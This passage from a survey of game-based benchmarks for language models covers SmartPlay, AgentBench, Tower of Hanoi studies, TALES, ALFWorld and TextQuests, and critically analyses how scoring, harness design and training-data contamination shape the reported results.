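For planning, the degrees are 1 for the bandit game, rock-paper-scissors and Minecraft; 2 for Messenger; and 3 for Tower of Hanoi and Crafter. Using the level 2 result for Messenger and weighting each score by its degree, the March version of GPT-4 gets (0.97 + 0.98 + 0.59 + 2 × 0.97 + 3 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.32) / 11, or 0.74.

SmartPlay's scores do not isolate these nine abilities, although *Observer, Not Player* (2025) describes the set of games as doing so. Reasoning and planning have the same degrees in all six games, so every model must get the same score for both. The lowest degree is 1, not 0, so even slot machines count towards spatial reasoning. GPT-4's spatial reasoning score is 0.72, but it drops to 0.62 if the degrees start at 0. Each ability score averages the same six games, so GPT-4's nine scores all lie between 0.69 and 0.81.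 Wu and colleagues name learning from interactions, handling mistakes and spatial reasoning as GPT-4's weaker abilities, but the differences are small and depend heavily on how they chose the degrees.

A player can also do well or badly in these games for reasons unrelated to the listed abilities. Crafter, for example, has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, and at every step the score increases by the number unlocked so far. By that definition, a player who unlocked one achievement at the start and then survived all 10,000 steps would score almost 10,000, while the experts averaged 2,680. A low score may therefore mean that the player died early, even if it had planned well until then.

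Crafter's manual also omits how much material some items require. GPT-4 regularly tried to build a table with one piece of wood, failed, and recovered by collecting a second. Wu and colleagues wanted to test this kind of learning, but the prompt includes only five past steps, so the lesson soon drops out of it, along with the location of the nearest water. On its own, GPT-4's score of about 0.3 could reflect poor planning, the short memory imposed by the harness, early deaths, or unfamiliarity with a game that the human players knew well.

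Tower of Hanoi has the opposite problem, because a player can score well without making progress. The score is the number of disks on the goal peg. The shortest solution for three disks takes seven moves, and the score after each is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. A player following this solution has a score of 0 after three moves. Another player could use those three moves to stack the two smaller disks on the goal peg, for a normalised score of 0.67, but would still need seven more moves, as many as at the start, because the largest disk has to go there first. Claude and Bard both averaged 0.67, and Llama 2 13B's 0.37 is little more than the credit for one correct move.

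GPT-4 solved most of its games. The March version averaged 2.7 disks over ten games, or 27 of 30 in total, so it must have solved between seven and nine games. It had 30 steps for a puzzle that can be solved in seven moves, so it could make many mistakes and still finish. It had probably also seen the puzzle in training. Wu and colleagues report that all the models could give the solution from the starting position, but that most became confused after a few moves, when the disks were spread over three pegs. They suspect that such positions are rare in training data. If so, contamination helps much less after the opening moves.

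Other researchers try to infer the abilities from the results instead of assigning them in advance. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) arranges scores in a table of models and tests and looks for a few hidden factors that reproduce it. It calculates a model's score on a test by multiplying the model's strength in each factor by the test's reliance on that factor, then adding the products. This avoids choosing degrees by hand, but someone still has to decide what each factor means. One, for example, seems to be coding.

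*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) compares game results with separate tests of mental abilities. Working memory seemed to matter more in games, and planning more in ordinary question-and-answer tests. The researchers call this analysis speculative because few such tests suit language models. The finding about memory is still a useful hint because SmartPlay's nine abilities don't include it.

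### The games in AgentBench

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, tested 27 models on eight kinds of task. Five involve computer systems, databases or websites, and three are games:

- In the card game, Aquawar, the model commands a team of fish with different talents against a simple program.
- In the lateral thinking puzzles, the model hears the outline of a strange story and has to find out what happened by asking questions. The host, also a program, answers only "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". The score is game progress, here the share of the hidden plot points that the model has guessed.
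- In the household tasks, the model moves through a home described in text and carries out an instruction such as putting a pan on the dining table. These tasks come from ALFWorld, which later became part of TALES.

| Game | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | GPT-3.5 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game (wins) | 74.5% | 55.5% | 33.7% | 26.4% (Llama 2 13B) |
| Lateral thinking puzzles (game progress) | 16.6% | 8.4% | 10.5% | 8.0% (Vicuna 13B) |
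| Household tasks (successes) | 78.0% | 54.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% (Guanaco 65B) |

GPT-4 was far ahead of the open models of the time, none of which had more than 70 billion parameters. The last column overstates the overall performance of any single open model, because a different one was best at each game. But GPT-4 found only about one plot point in six in the puzzles. The household tasks have an explicit goal, and common sense suggests where to look for a pan, whereas the puzzles require the player to think of an unlikely explanation and then test it.

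Liu and colleagues also recorded how runs ended. These figures combine all the models, most of which were much weaker than GPT-4.

| How the run ended | Card game | Puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 51.2% | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| Invalid format | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Invalid action | 10.2% | 0% | 64.1% |
| Step limit or endless repetition | 0% | 82.5% | 22.1% |
| Full context window | 0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |

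In the card game, about half the runs ended normally, but the models won only 12% of the time on average, so they lost most of the games they finished. In the household tasks, the average success rate was 13.0%, almost the same as the share of runs that ended normally, so the models succeeded in nearly every task they finished. They usually failed by choosing an action outside the permitted set.

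Liu and colleagues attribute invalid formats and actions mostly to poor instruction following. That is a weakness in an agent, but we can infer little from it about whether the model could have found the pan. The same mistake matters very little in *Zork I*, because the parser rejects a bad command and lets the player try another.

Most of the puzzle runs ended at the step limit because a run continues until the player solves the puzzle or has no questions left. Context windows rarely filled up because the harness dropped older messages once the record passed about 3,500 tokens. Only two old models, with windows of 2,048 tokens, ran out of space. We therefore can't tell from the table how often a model failed because the harness had removed something it needed.

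### Tower of Hanoi and *The Illusion of Thinking*

The shortest solution to Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked reasoning models to write out whole solutions and found that accuracy fell to near zero at about eight disks, even when the prompt contained the algorithm. They saw this as a limit on reasoning. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that models deliberately shortened long move lists, that the scoring counted this as failure, and that some cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. In a small number of trials, models also wrote correct programs for 15 disks. But Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the token limits, which leave room for about 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the largest towers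 and the unsolvable crossings, and pointed out that the first wrong move with eight disks came at around move 40. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed at around eight disks, though it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs of people when a solution existed. Output limits and scoring explain the results for the largest towers and the impossible crossings, but not the collapse at eight disks.

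Small mistakes that add up are a better explanation, but a constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results. If a model made a mistake on one move in 40, it would complete the 255 moves for eight disks only 0.2% of the time (0.975²⁵⁵). It would also complete the 31 moves for five disks only 46% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time. As disks are added, the actual success rate stays high for longer and then falls more steeply than a constant error rate would predict.

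Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derived a curve of this shape. They assume that a model's attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of the text, is slightly inaccurate, and that these inaccuracies build up over a long text until they tip the model into a wrong answer. For a task of length c, the predicted accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

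where r measures the noise, q is roughly the number of plausible wrong directions, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. They tested this on Tower of Hanoi with shuffled disk labels, to rule out memorized solutions, and with an algorithm that gives every move. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, and it followed the curve well for Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1. This supports the view that the models fail at long, exact execution and not at finding the method. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit for other reasons too, and it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

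A different harness can remove most of these errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for one move. The harness repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong.

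If each answer is right with probability p and mistakes are independent, the wrong answer wins such a vote with a probability of about ((1 − p)/p)³. With one mistake per thousand answers, that probability is about one in a billion, which gives 0.001 expected errors over the whole puzzle, and the system made none. It was given the strategy, so it did not have to plan, but the result shows that a failure at eight disks is weak evidence of what the same kind of model can do in another harness.

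### Later models on short games

Newer tests use harder games. Crafter is now part of BALROG, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports GPT-5.4's scores on individual ARC-AGI-3 games in eight settings, which differ in how the model records its theory of the game and how long it reasons. GPT-5.4 scored 100 on one game in six of the eight settings, but never got above 25 on another. On a third, its score rose from 0.83 to 93.88 when only the reasoning effort increased. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% overall in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

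*From Watching to Playing* (2026) reports similar variation in eight small video games. In its harness, PLAYSMITH, a model builds a program that simulates the game and uses it to play. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best average normalised score, 0.706, and led on five games, but it scored zero on *Happy Hop*, where the weaker GPT-6 Luna averaged 9.3 points. The harness also affected scores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 0.103 when it played directly from the screen and 0.299 with PLAYSMITH.

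## TALES: high scores on generated games, low scores on games written for people

Models did well on many of the short games above and badly on *Zork I*, but the harnesses differed as much as the games did. In TALES, Cui and colleagues kept the harness almost the same across 122 games from five existing families. They released their first results in April 2025, and by October 2026 they had tested 76 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. A model gets three sentences of instructions, 100 steps per game and usually five runs, but no worked examples or list of valid actions.

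### The five families

Researchers built the first four families to train and test programs, but the Jericho games were written for people to play.

| Family | Games | Average solution, in steps | The player's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 14 | Find the ingredients of a recipe and prepare them as it directs |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33 | Small exercises, such as arithmetic, reading a map or repeating commands |
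| ALFWorld | 12 | 6 | Do a household chore, such as cooling an apple and putting it on a counter |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 42 | Do an elementary-school science task, such as melting lead |
| Jericho | 54 | 87 | Play a complete adventure |

Two of these averages are misleading. Nine of the 16 TextWorldExpress games are versions of Simon Says, in which the player repeats 10, 50 or 100 commands, and the other seven games take only about seven steps each. The Jericho average apparently counts each walkthrough only up to step 100. In 33 of the 54 games, a player following the walkthrough still scores points after that step, and the true average must be above 160 steps.

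The families also differ in how much a player can learn from a mistake. In TextWorld, ScienceWorld and Jericho, the parser accepts some variation in wording, and the error messages explain what went wrong. TextWorldExpress has a stricter parser, and typing "help" only repeats the task. ALFWorld prints "Nothing happens." after every failed command, whether the wording was wrong or the action was impossible, for example because the player can hold only one object. It also gives no points until the chore is complete, which makes it harder than its short solutions suggest. Mistakes are easier to recover from in ScienceWorld, where many tasks have several solutions and a player can restart the game after reaching a dead state. For example, a player can heat something in the kitchen oven or in the workshop's blast furnace.

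In *Utilizing GPT-4 to Solve TextWorld Commonsense Games Efficiently*, Zhuo and Murata (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo clearer feedback in games about tidying up. When the player puts a shirt in the chest of drawers, the standard game reports that the shirt is there but not that it belongs in the wardrobe. Zhuo and Murata added a line saying that the position was wrong. With this line, a worked example and a list of valid actions, the model completed all the easy and medium games and earned 70% of the points on the hard ones, compared with 57% for the best trained program. The test covered only five games per level, each run once. TALES includes a game of this kind without the extra help, and most of the models in its first round of tests scored 50% or less on it.

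### Scores by family

The table gives scores as percentages of the maximum. The first four models are from 2024 and 2025, and the last two are newer. The scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are from runs without extended reasoning.

| Family | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 (medium effort) | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 83.6 | 95.3 | 97.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
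| TextWorldExpress | 80.6 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 100 |
| ALFWorld | 56.7 | 83.3 | 81.7 | 88.3 | 100 | 100 |
| ScienceWorld | 61.4 | 76.1 | 72.4 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| Jericho | 5.6 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 22.2 | 22.8 |
| All 122 games | 40.6 | 49.9 | 52.1 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 64.2 |

Even GPT-4o solved most of the TextWorld games. It lost most of its points on the largest one, where it scored 14.5%. That game has 12 rooms, a recipe with three ingredients and a solution of 44 moves. The newest models score close to the maximum in the first four families.

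o3's overall score of 58.7% is an average over games, so a family with more games counts for more. Jericho has 54 of the 122 games and makes up 44% of the total:

(10 × 100 + 16 × 91.9 + 12 × 88.3 + 30 × 93.0 + 54 × 15.7) / 122 ≈ 58.7

If the five families counted equally, o3 would score (100 + 91.9 + 88.3 + 93.0 + 15.7) / 5, or 77.8%. The choice of average can also reverse a ranking. OpenAI's o1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 44.2% to 43.5% in the average over games, but would lose by 57.3% to 64.0% in an average over families. The main reason is ALFWorld, where o1 scored 28.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83.3%. ALFWorld makes up 10% of the average over games and 20% of the average over families.

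Cui and colleagues defend weighting every game equally by comparing TALES to an exam in which most of the points are fairly easy to get and the rest take far more work. Weighting every family equally would make one TextWorld game count as much as 5.4 Jericho games, which is hard to justify. But o3 scored at least 88% in four families and 16% in the fifth, so neither average describes its performance well, and the scores by family are more useful.

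### What 15.7% on Jericho means

The step limit lowers the Jericho scores. Following the walkthroughs for 100 steps earns only 58.2% of the points on average, and o3 earned a little over a quarter of that. A model can outscore a walkthrough over the same number of steps, because a walkthrough is a route to the end of the game and not the fastest way to collect points. On *Zork I*, for example, Claude Opus 5 averaged 32.2% after 100 steps, slightly more than the walkthrough's 29.1%.

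But the 100-step limit explains only a small part of o3's low score. In 21 of the 54 games, the walkthrough reaches its final score within 100 steps, and o3 still did badly on some of these. It scored 40% on *Snack Time!*, which takes fewer than 50 steps, and 0% on *The Weapon*. When Cui and colleagues let o3 play *Zork I* for 1,000 steps, its score rose from 13.3% to only 20.9%, still below the walkthrough's score after 100 steps.

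The best-known summary of TALES is that even the top models fail to reach a threshold score on games "designed for human enjoyment", but the threshold differs between versions. It is 15% in one version of the abstract by Cui and colleagues. It is 12% in the abstract on Microsoft's project page, although a table further down that page lists o3 at 15.7%. In the newest version of the paper it is 25%, and GPT-6 Astra already scores 24.9%.

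Small differences between Jericho scores mean little. Claude Opus 4.6's score had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.8 points between runs, so an average of five runs has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.8 points. If o3's scores varied by a similar amount, its 15.7% would be hard to distinguish from 15%.

### Simon Says

Cui and colleagues added Simon Says to TALES as a minimal test. In the basic version, the game prints a command at each step and the player repeats it. In the memory version, the player gets the whole list at the start and has to enter the commands in order. Every correct command earns a point, and a mistake restarts the game. The researchers advise against testing a model on the other games if it can't do this.

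The correlation between a model's average on Simon Says and its score on all of TALES is 0.79, so a straight-line fit based on the Simon Says averages accounts for 62% of the variation in overall scores (0.79 squared is 0.62). The correlation is slightly inflated because the Simon Says games make up 7% of the overall score.

This correlation does not show that following a list makes a model good at adventures. The models range from one with under a billion parameters, which scored 0.7% overall, to the strongest available. Over such a range, models that are better at one task tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on nearly any two language tests would correlate. To test for causation, researchers would have to improve list-following in a single model and see whether its adventure scores also rose.

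Some individual models are also far from the line. The Simon Says averages below come from the first round of tests.

| Model | Nine Simon Says games | All 122 games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.8% | 21.8% |
| o1 | 75.6% | 44.2% |

In Simon Says, GPT-4o mini could repeat 100 commands from memory almost perfectly, but its overall score was less than half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. o1 often lost track of its position in the long lists, yet its overall score was twice GPT-4o mini's. Simon Says is therefore an easy way to screen out very weak models, but its scores can't be used to rank the others.

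### Mistakes in the transcripts

To see how models fail, Cui and colleagues read 28 transcripts of four Claude configurations on seven difficult games and labelled every action that showed a failure of reasoning. They used four categories and give an example of each:

- Spatial reasoning: Claude 3.5 Haiku had to melt lead in ScienceWorld. It walked from the kitchen through the hallway to the workshop, picked up a pot of lead, and entered "go kitchen", although the hallway was in between.
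- Deductive reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to freeze lead and was still looking for some. It opened the kitchen freezer, where nobody would expect to find lead.
- Inductive reasoning: in *Zork I*, Claude 3.5 Haiku typed "pray" and read, "If you pray enough, your prayers may be answered." It went on praying for 36 steps.
- Grounded reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, tried to take a red wire in the kitchen. The wire was in the workshop, which it had left.

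Some of these labels are debatable. Opening the freezer takes one step, and a player who has to freeze something has a good reason to look at it. The first few prayers were also reasonable, since the game's reply suggests repeating them.

Inductive failures were the most common. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 25.3 inductive failures per game out of 39.1 failures of all kinds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning averaged 2.1 out of 5.7. However, the researchers counted every step of a loop as a separate failure, so a single run of 36 prayers adds about five failures to a seven-game average. The numbers therefore depend more on how long a model stays stuck than on how often it misunderstands something.

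Cui and colleagues also wrote programs that search all the transcripts for two kinds of mistake: repeating a command that has already failed, and trying to use something that isn't there. The ten best models made 4.4 to 9.5 such mistakes per game, compared with a median of 32 for all configurations. Ranking the models by fewest mistakes gave nearly the same order as ranking them by score, partly because a model that finishes a game early has fewer steps to make mistakes in. The programs can't detect poor planning, since a player exploring sensibly and one wasting time may type the same commands.

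Poor planning still seems to be the main problem in Jericho. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had 40 points in *Zork I* by step 71 and spent the last 30 steps walking through places it had already seen. Five strong reasoning models scored 16.2% on Jericho, while five strong models that answered without long reasoning scored 10.0%. The reasoning models were also more likely to gain points in the last 25 steps (33.6% of runs against 19.5%), but both groups fell into repeating cycles in about half their runs. Reasoning may not be the cause of the gap, because the groups consist of different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run either way, scored 52.5% on all of TALES with reasoning and 52.1% without it.

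### ALFWorld: prompting, retries and a search script

Researchers have tested models on ALFWorld for longer than on most of these games, and prompting and retries once raised scores there a lot. The usual test is 134 chores in rooms the agents did not see in training. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues gave PaLM, a large Google model, worked examples in which the player writes down a thought before some of its actions, such as where a pan is likely to be or what remains to be done. PaLM completed 71% of the chores with the best of six such prompts, compared with 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. The six ReAct prompts averaged 57%, so the choice of examples also mattered a lot.

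*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) added retries. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short note on what had gone wrong, which the harness included in the next attempt. Within 12 attempts the agent had completed 130 of the 134 chores (97%), about 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without notes. Each retry used the same room with the same objects in the same places, so a note could record where the pan was. The 97% therefore measures how well a model does when it can return to a familiar room, and it isn't comparable with ReAct's 71%.

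Strong models no longer need either technique. Claude Opus 5 completed all 12 ALFWorld games in TALES in every run, with no examples and no notes from earlier attempts. Small models still struggle with chores that involve more than moving an object. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 4 26B, using ReAct prompting, completed 95.8% of the chores that only involve moving one object, none that also involve cleaning, heating or cooling it, and 20.1% overall. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT Luna, with 87.5% on the simplest chores and 19.0% on cooling. *HarnessX* (2026) found that better prompts were enough to help stronger models on ALFWorld, while weaker ones needed changes to the rest of the harness.

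Small models can also score high when trained on the games. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports success rates of about 85% to 93% on ALFWorld for several training methods, and treats the benchmark as having little room left for improvement. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), a new method raised the success rate from 89.1% to 95.3%, and the agent revisited places less often.

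*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) used a simple script called Patrol to test whether a success rate above 90% shows that an agent searches intelligently and keeps track of what it has done. Patrol uses the training games to count how often each kind of object lies in each kind of container, and it visits the most likely containers first. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there. Once it has found the object, it carries out a fixed sequence, such as take, clean and place. Patrol completed all 134 chores, taking 9.7 steps on average.

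Trained agents usually receive a list of valid actions, which includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is in that cabinet. A version of the Patrol script that read only this list, without the room descriptions, also completed every chore. Chen and Chen then tested trained agents with the descriptions left blank, with false "take" entries in the list, or with both. Their strongest agent was a 7-billion-parameter open model trained with a method called GiGPO.

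| Player | Normal game | Blank descriptions | False entries in the list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, reading descriptions | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Patrol, reading the list | 100% | – | 18.7% | – |
| Trained 7B model | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% |

The trained model needed at least one of the two sources of information. When the researchers made some actions fail silently, it retried the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases and usually did not detect the problem until its next step was impossible. When the task description named a wrong location, the model always went there first, and its success rate fell by 26.9 points. The agents' training included no failing actions or false hints, so the results may partly reflect unfamiliarity.

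Patrol weakens the case for ALFWorld as a test of planning, but it doesn't explain away the scores in TALES. The script had a table of likely locations and the right commands for each chore, while a model in TALES has neither and must find the right wording with "Nothing happens." as its only error message. Cui and colleagues found that adding lists of valid actions during training greatly improved a small model's results on ALFWorld and TextWorldExpress but worsened them on ScienceWorld, where the lists are very long and include actions that lead to dead states.

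### Jericho with 500 steps

When Cui and colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026, they skipped the generated games and extended the Jericho runs to 500 steps. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 played each game five times, with maximum reasoning effort and the whole history in the context window. They could not save or undo. In the table, "short" games are the 21 whose walkthroughs earn all their points within 100 steps, and "long" games are the other 33.

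| Player | All games, 100 steps | All games, 500 steps | Short games, 500 steps | Long games, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9% | 66.9% | 98% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0% | 57.0% | 82% | 41% |
| Walkthrough | 58.2% | 95.8% | nearly 100% | 93% |

The 100-step limit hides most of what these models can do, though it hid little of what o3 could do on *Zork I*. GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved the short games, so a game is no longer hard just because it was written for people. On the long games, the model still scores only about half as many points as the walkthrough does in the same number of steps.

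In an earlier experiment with seven models, Cui and colleagues looked for signs that a model would benefit from more steps. The best sign was whether the model was still reaching new situations near the end of its first 100 steps, which had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the later gain. That is high, but it is based on only seven models and is the best result from several measures they tried.

Other 2026 results on Jericho are hard to compare with these. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instructs the model to choose only from a list of valid actions. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) uses 20 of the games and determines success from the points, because the games' own success signals are unreliable. *Meta-TTL* (2026) lets an agent play a game six times, with new advice before each attempt.

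Contamination probably explains some of the progress. On its first step in *Zork I*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included the words "I know the classic walkthrough", and Claude Opus 5.5 earned every point in that game in all five runs. But knowing about a game is not enough to win it. *Sorcerer* and *Spellbreaker* are also well-known Infocom games, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 10.0% and 11.7% on them after 500 steps, the same scores Claude Opus 5 had reached after 100. Cui and colleagues think the main advance is that the model can recover from setbacks. Earlier models also began sequences they remembered, but they went in circles after a death or an unexpected event, whereas GPT-6 Astra returns to the plan.

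The researchers also ran GPT-6 Astra on *Break-In*, a less documented game outside TALES, with the built-in hints switched off. In one puzzle, a rooster guards a chicken coop, and the player can get past it by wearing a red hat, which looks like a rooster's comb. The model made this connection at step 177, put the hat on at step 217 and was inside the coop by step 231. This is one puzzle in one run, and the training data may still have included some text about the game, but the result is better evidence of puzzle-solving than a perfect score on *Zork I*.

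## TextQuests: 25 Infocom adventures with and without hints

In the Jericho runs of TALES, models got no hints and could not undo a mistake. People who bought these games in the 1980s could save their position at any time and buy a hint booklet when they got stuck. TextQuests, released in July 2025 by Phan and colleagues at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave models both kinds of help. It consists of 25 Infocom games, including the three *Zork* games, detective stories such as *Deadline* and *The Witness*, and an adaptation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

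### How a run works

A run lasts 500 steps unless the model finishes the game sooner. At each step, the model writes a short explanation and one command. The harness keeps the whole history, including these explanations, for the model to read at later steps, but leaves out a reasoning model's chain of thought.

TextQuests gives models no notepad, map or other tools, because Phan and colleagues wanted to test the model rather than the harness, the program around it. In demonstrations of Claude and Gemini playing *Pokémon*, the harness often summarised the history, found paths or kept notes, which made it hard to tell how much the model had contributed.

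The prompt names the game, gives its maximum score, and sets the goal of finishing it. The name probably helps a model recall any text about the game from its training data.

The harness saves the game after every command, so a model can enter "restore 120", for example, to return to step 120. This rewinds the game but not the model's context window, which still contains everything that happened after step 120. If the model dropped its lantern at step 150 and then restored step 120, it has the lantern again, although its context still includes the command to drop it.

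Infocom packed its games with printed extras, known as "feelies", and some puzzles depend on information in them. TextQuests always gives models this text, with or without hints, which may matter when comparing its results with those of other tests. In *Sorcerer*, for example, a trunk near the start opens only with a colour code printed on one of the extras. The short instructions in TALES don't include this code, so a model that doesn't remember it could get stuck there however well it reasons. This might help explain GPT-6 Astra's low score on that game.

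In the runs with hints, the prompt also contains the game's whole hint booklet. Infocom called these booklets InvisiClues because it printed the answers in invisible ink, and readers revealed them one at a time with a special pen. The answers to each question become increasingly explicit, so a person could stop after the first, but a model has all of them from the start.

The booklets give less help than a walkthrough would. For the dam in *Zork I*, the answers are that the player can turn a bolt on the control panel with a wrench, but must first activate the panel with buttons in the Maintenance Room. The model still has to find the room and the wrench, work out which button to press, return to the dam and word each command so that the parser accepts it.

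Other hints mainly prevent wasted effort or mistakes. According to the *Wishbringer* booklet, the player can't unlock one gate and should leave by another. The booklet also recommends keeping an umbrella, since a magic wish for rain works only if the player has one.

### Progress instead of points

Most earlier tests used the points the games award. Phan and colleagues consider these a weak measure of progress toward the end of a game, because the designers often used points to reward exploration or encourage replaying. *The Witness*, for example, has as many as 30 endings. In the mysteries *The Witness* and *Moonmist*, a player can complete the story without getting the maximum score.

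Phan and colleagues therefore use game progress, with a checkpoint for each puzzle or event that a player has to get through to finish:

P(g) = the highest percentage of game g's checkpoints that the model has completed at any point in the run

average progress = [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(25)] / 25

Suppose a game has 20 checkpoints. A model completes eight of them and then falls down a shaft. It restores an earlier position with five completed and completes two more, for a total of seven. Its progress is still 8/20, or 40%, because eight is the most it had at any point. This rule suits a game with a restore command, since a model never loses credit by going back to try something else.

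Checkpoints are easier to define for some games than for others. *Zork I* has a fairly clear list of necessary puzzles, but for a story with 30 endings, the tester has to decide which ones count as finishing it.

### Results

Phan and colleagues tested 22 models, of which the table shows 13. Progress is a percentage, and the gain is in percentage points.

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Gain | Games finished with hints |
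|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 71.2 | 33.4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 34.1 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 30.2 | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 29.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7 | 57.2 | 32.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 37.4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 37.5 | 14.7 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4 | 32.2 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 18.9 | 41.9 | 23.0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9 | 42.1 | 26.2 | 1 |
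| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 2.9 | 0 |

None of the 22 models finished a game without hints. With hints, GPT-5 finished five games and averaged 71.2% across all 25. Each finished game counts as 100%, so it averaged 64% on the other 20.

These results are hard to compare with human play because Phan and colleagues measured the models against an ideal walkthrough, not against people. A first-time player might not finish one of these games in 500 steps either. The estimate that a game can take more than 30 hours comes from a 1983 newspaper article.

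Each model played each game once with hints and once without, so small differences in score are weak evidence. If progress on a single game had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the difference between two models' averages over 25 games would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. GPT-5's lead of 3.9 points over Claude Opus 4.1 without hints could easily be luck, and the scores can't show which of Grok 4 and o3 is better. A gain of 30 points from the hints is too large to be luck.

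Larger models usually did much better than smaller ones from the same company. Without hints, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 each got more than twice as far as their mini versions (GPT-4.1 mini reached 10.6%). Grok 3 was a partial exception, slightly behind Grok 3 mini without hints but well ahead of it with them.

Models that wrote more before each command also tended to score higher, up to a point. No model finished a game without hints, so each took the full 500 steps in all 25 games, or 12,500 steps. Dividing each model's total output by 12,500 gives about 800 tokens per step for o3, 250 for Claude Opus 4, 220 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56 for GPT-4.1. Yet GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, got almost as far without hints as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote four times as much.

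Phan and colleagues suggest that an efficient agent would think little before a simple move and more before a puzzle. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) cites TextQuests as evidence that agents spend the same computation on every step. The token counts don't support this, since o3's longest output was about 6,200 tokens, nearly eight times its average. o3 evidently varied its effort, but the counts don't show whether it spent the extra effort on the right steps.

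### What the gap between the two modes measures

A simple interpretation is that the hints solve the puzzles, so the gap between scores with and without hints shows how much of a model's difficulty lies in solving them. On this view, GPT-5 lost 33.4 points because it could not solve the puzzles itself, and the 28.8 points it still missed with hints came from other problems, such as finding its way, keeping track of objects and phrasing commands correctly.

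This interpretation is partly right for GPT-5 but fails for other models. Without hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 got almost equally far, at 23.2% and 22.8%. With the same hint booklets, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 60.6% and GPT-4.1 only 37.5%. If the gap between scores with and without hints measured missing insight, GPT-4.1 would have lacked less insight than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Haiku 3.5, with a gap of 1.1 points, would have lacked almost none. It is much more likely that the weaker models could not use the hints.

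The gap therefore depends on both how much a model needs the information in the booklet and how well it can act on it. To act on a hint, the model has to find the relevant question in a long document, recognise that it applies now, and turn the answer into a series of commands. The dam puzzle requires all of this even though the booklet gives away the main idea. A large gap, like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, is good evidence that a model can follow written guidance over hundreds of steps. A small gap can have different causes, so it has to be read alongside the scores. Claude Haiku 3.5 made little progress in either mode, so its gap was small because it could not make use of the hints. A model that scored 95% in both modes would also have a small gap, but because it had little need for them.

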